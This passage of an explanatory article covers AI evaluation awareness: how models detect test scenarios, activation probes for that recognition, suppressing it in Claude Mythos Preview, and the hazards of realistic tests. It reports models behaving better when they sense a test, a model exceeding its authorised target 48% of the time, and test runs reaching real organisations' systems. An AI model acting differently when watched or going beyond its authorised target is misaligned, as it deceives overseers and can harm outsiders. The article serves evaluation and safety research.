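The most obvious remedy is to make test scenarios more realistic. Testers can ask other models whether a scenario looks like a test, as Li and colleagues did, and rewrite it until those models can no longer identify it as one. But testers will have to repeat this work for new models, because OpenAI finds that each generation gets better at detecting made-up data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour.

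Tests built from real use start with more realistic material. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model may still detect that a simulated tool responds differently from a real one. Li and colleagues also found that replayed conversations keep traces of the original model. Every model they asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and the differences between companies' models remained even after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages.

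Developers can also build tests from real incidents. OpenAI says that its models behaved more safely in production when it improved their results on such tests. If others could confirm this, it would be better evidence for the tests than realism alone, because it links a change in score to a change in behaviour in use. OpenAI later built a test informed by the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The system card cautions that Astra's lack of failures doesn't establish that it is reliable in all settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

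Testers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even when it doesn't mention this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to tell each model either that it was talking to a real user or that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations to find a direction that should represent testing. In all six open-weight models they studied, this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations, with a score above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was a poor predictor of which outputs would contain one.

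The internal signal may therefore show that a model recognizes a test even when testers can't tell from what it writes. The signal may also partly reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat. With a score of 0.7, it would rank a real conversation as more test-like than a benchmark question in about three of every ten pairs.

Researchers can also suppress the signal to see how the model behaves without it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from operators, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less often overall than two earlier Claude models did without the intervention. This suggests that recognising tests accounted for some of Mythos Preview's good behaviour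 but not most of it, provided that the intervention removed that recognition and had no other effect. That condition is hard to verify, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong interventions sometimes made a model return nothing at all.

### The hazards of realistic tests

A more realistic test can also do real damage if it goes wrong. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, some misconfigured tests in 2026 let models reach real organisations' systems. A model that mistakes its environment for a simulation may take more risks, because actions in a simulation would have no real consequences.

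Developers can reduce the danger by isolating the test and watching it closely. After that attack, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for its most capable models and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run. But isolation can make a test easier for a model to recognise, because a simulated internet may have missing pages or give odd responses. Testers may have to accept a less realistic scenario when the behaviour they want to study could harm outsiders.

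Making a safe test realistic can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a benchmark with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which could have made other people's systems part of the test.
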